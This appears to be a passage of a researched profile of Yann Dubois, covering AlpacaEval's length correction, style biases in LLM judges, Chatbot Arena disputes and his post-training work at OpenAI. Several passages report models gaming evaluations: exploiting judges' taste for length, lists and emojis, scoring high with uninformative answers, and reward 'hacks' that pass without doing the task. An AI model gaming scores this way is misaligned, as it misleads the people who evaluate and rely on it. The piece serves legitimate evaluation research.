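Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on the instruction, while its corrected rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the models they tested, the normalized variation between prompts fell from 25% to 10%. On the leaderboard, the correction lowered Snorkel-Mistral to 30.0% and raised the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 30.2%. AlpacaEval adopted the corrected score as its default in March 2024, a month before the paper appeared.

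They also compared the ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. With the length correction, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The bootstrap p-value, calculated by repeatedly resampling the data, was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The correlation also depends on the choice of models. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Chatbot Arena, reported 0.91 for 20 top models, which differ less from one another. LMSYS was promoting a rival benchmark, for which it reported 0.94.

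Two simpler corrections did fairly well. One averages the win rate separately over cases where the model's answer was longer and cases where it was shorter. It reached a correlation of 0.95, but cutting the bad answers short raised its score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the length difference. It reached 0.96, and the same trick raised its score by 3.6 points, compared with 8.5 for the regression. The regression is therefore preferred partly because it is easier to interpret.

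### When length carries content

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, and the regression cannot reliably separate useful content from padding. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 wrote concise, detailed or quality-enhanced answers and people compared them with AlpacaEval's baseline. In all three cases, the raw win rate was closer than the length-controlled one to the human win rate. For the concise answers, the win rate was 10.8% with human judges, 16.0% with the raw judge and 35.2% after length control.

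That comparison is not quite fair to the correction, which estimates the win rate at equal length, because the human raters saw answers of different lengths. The same study also had people compare answers with a baseline of similar length, and the corrected score was closer to those votes than the raw score in all three cases. But for the quality-enhanced answers, the corrected score was 49.4%, while the human win rate was 58.9% even at similar length, so the correction seems to have removed credit for real quality along with the effect of length. A length-controlled win rate is therefore a poor guide to how much people will like a model's answers as it actually writes them.

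The correction also leaves other biases in place. *From Lists to Emojis* found that models can rise on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena by exploiting preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Scoring several qualities separately, much as HELM Instruct had done, made LLM judges more accurate but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found no correlation between LLM judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues later obtained high scores with uninformative answers.

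Dubois and colleagues limited their claims to length and suggested correcting for other biases by adding terms to the regression. They briefly checked whether judges favor their own answers and found a small effect. The ranking of five models was the same whether the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large, and Claude still preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own.

### Chatbot Arena as a yardstick

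LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, soon applied the same idea to human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), which cites the AlpacaEval paper, it added length and formatting to the regression behind its ranking. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the next largest was 0.031, for lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that length may correlate with real quality, for instance when an answer explains its reasoning step by step.

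This complicates the 0.98 correlation, because the human ranking that Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval against also favored long answers. Correcting AlpacaEval for length could have made the two rankings less alike, but they became more alike, perhaps because the judge's bias was stronger than the voters' or because models on AlpacaEval had exploited it more. Dubois and colleagues had called the Arena only a "silver standard" and acknowledged that its visitors might focus on surface features.

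A year later, the dispute shifted from how people voted in the Arena to how it was run. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena comparisons and found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%.

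LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test privately under a policy public since March 2024. It estimated the benefit at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes arrived. It also objected that the training experiment used an LLM judge and no human votes. That objection is sound, but it does not answer the complaint about unequal access to data. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters models in the Arena. LMArena promised to label some scores provisional and to mark retired models clearly.

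Most of this concerns events after March 2024, so it does little to undermine the original correlation, but it weakens the case for treating a close match with the Arena as proof of a good benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers, not how well models perform in long tasks with real consequences.

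### Use since 2024

The correction has lasted better than the leaderboard it was made for. In 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended the Arena's version to emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another 2025 ranking based on human votes, which adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Style bias in LLM judges remained a concern in 2026, when *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* cited Feuer's findings as evidence that judges often rank pleasing answers above factual ones.

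AlpacaEval's scores now look like a record of 2023 and 2024. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the software vendor Klu, the latest official results date from December 27, 2024 and include none of the leading models released in 2026. Developers may still run the test privately, which was its original purpose. The software behind HELM Instruct entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

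## What has he done and said at OpenAI?

Dubois probably moved to OpenAI in the second half of 2024, though the exact date is uncertain. Stanford still introduced him as a PhD student when he gave the CS229 lecture that summer. On December 5, OpenAI released the full version of o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. SuperX, a site that profiles X users, reproduces a post from that day in which Dubois calls o1 the "first release I've been part of" at the company.

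In the May 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, he says he joined OpenAI after Stanford and a short spell in startups. He also recalls working with friends on a startup, which he doesn't name, when ChatGPT first launched. They considered building systems that remember their users and learn from them, but expected OpenAI to solve that quickly because it had the data, the users and the models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, before Alpaca, so if both remarks concern the same startup, he worked on it during his doctorate rather than after it.

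It is unconfirmed whether he finished his doctorate. He describes himself as a former PhD student, and no dissertation or degree record has surfaced. SuperX credits him with a Stanford PhD, but in a summary that appears to be machine-written. His X biography, as SuperX recorded it in November 2025, has only "PhD @StanfordAILab", which could describe a student or a graduate.

### From evaluation to the final training run

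His first project at OpenAI was on data and evaluation. He says he chose it because the area was getting too little attention, so work on it could have a large effect.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). In the launch video, Dubois had the model build an app for learning French. He recalls that the same demonstration failed in the last rehearsal but worked live. Over the next few days he answered complaints on X. Many users thought ChatGPT's Plus subscribers could give the model only 32,000 tokens of text at a time, too little for much coding work. Dubois explained that this limit applied to the chat model and that the reasoning version accepted 196,000, and he apologized that the release had not made this clear.

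On September 15, 2025, he gave the opening lecture of a Berkeley online course on AI agents. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2025) summarizes how he explained the training of the models behind these agents. Pre-training uses more than 10 trillion tokens, takes months, costs over $10 million in computing and is limited by the supply of data. Reinforcement learning on about a million problems with objective answers takes weeks and costs over $1 million. Its bottlenecks are "hacks", ways of scoring well without doing the task, and the environments in which the model practices. According to *Lecture 01* (2025), a set of notes on the same talk, this stage became important with o1. In the CS229 lecture a year earlier, he had called reinforcement learning a mess.

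By May 2026 he was co-leading Post-training Frontiers. Other teams at OpenAI each improve the model for one kind of use, such as coding. As Dubois describes it, his own team has three jobs:

- It decides which of the other teams' improvements go into the final training run, and gives those teams experiments that resemble the final model closely enough to test ideas on.
- It carries out the run on a very large number of processors and makes the different components work together.
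- It improves abilities that every use needs, such as following instructions, calling other software, memory and deciding how long to think about a question.

The first two jobs involve more than combining improvements, because a model built from separate efforts may be excellent at one task and erratic at the next. He says that perhaps half of the specialized teams contribute to a given release, and the others catch up in the next one.

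GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, was the team's latest model at the time of the interview. Matt Turck, whose MAD Podcast carried the interview, credits the team with leading the post-training, while Dubois stresses that the whole company took part. Dubois is proudest of the model's speed and says that most tasks run about twice as fast as before. He describes the aim as reaching the same accuracy with less thinking time. Training can make a model less like an undergraduate who might investigate ten approaches to a problem and more like an expert who goes straight to the likeliest one. It can also teach the model to abandon a bad approach earlier. Dubois gives no measurements for the doubling, and some of the gain came from engineers who made the model faster to run, so the figure doesn't show how much his team contributed.

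A slower version, GPT-5.5 Pro, does more computation for each question. Dubois rarely uses it because doubling the computation may improve accuracy only slightly, and he is too impatient to wait. He knows mathematicians who leave it running for an hour or two.

The interview is the latest dated evidence of his position, so it is uncertain whether he still co-led the team in late 2026.

### Why steady progress can feel sudden

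Turck asked whether AI progress was accelerating. Dubois answered that the underlying progress is fairly continuous, but a tool becomes useful only once it is reliable enough to trust. He thinks OpenAI's models crossed that threshold for the company's own work around December 2025.

His argument rests on how errors accumulate. An agent has some chance of making a mistake every few minutes, so the longer it works, the likelier it is that the final result is wrong. If each step goes wrong with probability *p* and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is

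(1 − *p*)ⁿ

In a hypothetical 100-step task, an error rate of 2% per step gives a success rate of 13%. Halving the error rate to 1% raises the success rate to 37%, and halving the error rate again raises the success rate to 61%. The agent goes from usually failing to usually succeeding, although its developers only made the same modest improvement twice. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so the formula exaggerates how fast errors build up, but it shows how steady improvement can produce an abrupt change in usefulness.

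Dubois gives two more reasons why the preceding months felt fast. OpenAI's researchers use each model to write the code and tools for training the next, which he had called a "capability flywheel" when GPT-5 came out. They had also begun to apply reinforcement learning to practical work instead of contests. He expects other professions to go through what programmers experienced, with progress that looks smooth over the long run but includes local jumps, and says he cannot predict when the next jump will come. He gives no measurement of the flywheel's strength, so this part of his account is an insider's impression.

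Dubois says he was wrong around 2024 to think that pre-training was starting to hit a wall. He now believes that larger models still bring large gains, and he cites Anthropic's models, which he infers are larger because they cost more per token. Prices also reflect profit margins and running costs, so they are only a rough guide to size.

### From contests to ordinary work

OpenAI's early reasoning models learned mainly from verifiable rewards, which means they trained on problems, such as mathematics questions, whose answers a program can check. Dubois says that the main change between late 2025 and early 2026 was applying the same algorithms to tasks whose answers a program can't check. A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it, often in 15 lines or fewer. A consultant, by contrast, has to work out what the client wants, find the relevant information and decide what to ignore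 before starting to reason about the problem. Dubois warns that a model's success in mathematics contests doesn't show that it can do this too, although people tend to assume so of a person who wins them.

He thinks training on one task carries over to others that need the same skill, even in different subjects. A model pre-trained on a lot of C++ can become excellent at it with very little further training in that language, because it learned the general skill of coding elsewhere. A model that handles ambiguity badly will do so in both law and finance. Skills can also conflict. A model trained to follow instructions to the letter may edit the wrong file if the user mistypes the file's name, whereas a person would probably have guessed which file the user meant.

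Long tasks are also difficult because the developer often learns only at the end whether the agent succeeded. It is hard to tell from that one result which of the many actions the agent took over several hours helped.

Dubois nevertheless sees no reason why models couldn't become as good in other fields as they are in coding and mathematics. He attributes the gap partly to the developers, who write code every day and notice at once what is wrong with a coding model but know much less about law. He attributes the rest to the difficulty of checking answers in other fields. A claimed security flaw can be tested immediately, whereas someone or something has to judge a legal argument.

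### Tests that turn into training data

He therefore thinks evaluation is at least as important as the improvements it measures, and that the field undervalues it. He says that researchers accepted some years ago that data matters, but that most still assume the best way to improve a model is to train it more.

Evaluation has also become harder as models have improved. An expert can list the bugs in a program, and a computer can check whether a model found them. But when the task is to build a website, there are many good answers and no list to check against. In some fields models now outperform most people, which leaves fewer people qualified to grade them.

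A good test also stops being useful quickly. Building one requires realistic tasks and a way of scoring answers, which are also what reinforcement learning needs. Even developers who avoid training on the test itself will train on similar material, and since skills carry over, scores rise until the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Much the same happened to AlpacaEval. Dubois presents the overlap between training and testing mostly as a practical nuisance. More seriously, if both use the same kind of scoring, a flaw in it will train the model to do the wrong thing, and the test won't reveal the error.

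### Can models judge work they could not do?

Dubois calls LLM judges "absolutely critical", and a large part of his team works on them. He argues that better models make better teachers for other models, which leads to still better models, and that better models also improve testing. He had evidence for a modest version of this idea in May 2024, before he joined OpenAI, when he noted on X that AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge rated the answers of the three top-ranked models above its own. He reasoned that if a model can recognize better answers than it writes, some narrow form of self-improvement is possible.

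That is weak support for the larger claim. The three models ranked at the top because the same judge had preferred them, so the observation shows that the judge did not always favor its own answers, but not, by itself, that the answers it preferred were better. A self-reinforcing loop can also pass on mistakes. If a judge overrates some quality, as AlpacaEval's judge seems to have overrated length, models trained on its judgments will learn to produce too much of it, and may also overrate it when they serve as judges.

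His account allows people and models to divide the work as a safeguard. In his example of the buggy program, the expert supplies the list of errors and the computer only applies it. A judge given detailed criteria relies less on its own taste than one asked which answer is better. But this works less well where experts can't say in advance what a good answer contains, which is where LLM judges are most needed. Experts could also grade a sample of the same work to find the judges' errors. Dubois does not propose this in the interview, and his remark about the shrinking number of qualified graders suggests it will become harder.

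### Invented facts

Judging also matters for his explanation of hallucination, a model's habit of stating invented facts with confidence. In the interview he repeats the idea from his CS229 lecture that imitating example answers may cause it, and credits a talk by the researcher John Schulman. He adds that reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, can help. If the model doesn't know of a relevant paper, it is very unlikely to invent a citation that happens to be correct, so training almost never rewards the invention and can penalize it.

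This depends on a scorer that catches the error, and AlpacaFarm's answer about Bismarck shows that a model trained on human preferences can still invent facts. It also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. Guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). The model should therefore always guess if there is no penalty, but answer only when it is more likely right than wrong if the penalty is 1 point. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model invent facts less or more often, depending on how the developer scores its answers.

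### Learning on the job

Dubois's startup had expected OpenAI to quickly solve continual learning, in which a model keeps improving as it is used. In 2026 he still considers the problem unsolved and is surprised that it has taken so long. He explains it with a friend's idea of graphing a worker's usefulness over time. On the first day at a company, a model may be more useful than most new employees. But the employee learns how the company works and gets better, while the model stays about where it started. Over months, the employee can be more useful in total.

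OpenAI's coding tool Codex can store memories, which Dubois finds helpful but far from sufficient. Inside companies, permissions and privacy limit what a system may carry from one person's work to another's. Those limits don't explain why models learn so little from a single user. Dubois says he doesn't know the reason, but he suspects that enough resources would solve the problem.

The missing knowledge is part of what he calls the "last mile", the work of fitting a model into a particular business. He believes this is more often the bottleneck than raw intelligence, because models lack the right permissions and connections to other software. He urges startups to work on it in specific industries, and expects the software they build around a model to need retuning whenever a better model arrives. He even suggests that if model development stopped and everyone perfected that software, people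 would already feel the effects of artificial general intelligence in every field.

That is hard to reconcile with his own point that models often lack the skills for messy work, such as coping with ambiguity or admitting what they don't know. Permissions and connections would not teach models those skills, though he does allow for some further training alongside the software, which might teach some of them.

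### Positive impact and risk

Turck also asked Dubois about a note on his website in which he tells quantitative trading firms not to contact him. Dubois replied that it is very important to him to consider the positive impact he is having on the world, "or at least the impact I'm trying to have." He didn't explain how he assesses that impact or how well his work at OpenAI achieves it.

Turck asks about technique, products and business, and neither he nor Dubois brings up catastrophic risk or the governance of AI. When cybersecurity comes up, Dubois uses it as an example of how well reinforcement learning works when results are easy to check, and does not discuss misuse. SuperX reproduces 17 of his roughly 550 posts on X, and none of these discusses catastrophic risk or governance either. The closest is a January 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with Anthropic's assistant, in which he counted it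 as an advantage that Anthropic's was harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking its rules. This sample is too small to show that he has never addressed these subjects in public. His silence in the interview is also weak evidence about what he thinks, because at Stanford he co-wrote ToolEmu, on dangerous mistakes by agents, and the Alpaca announcement, in which he and his colleagues weighed the risk of misuse.
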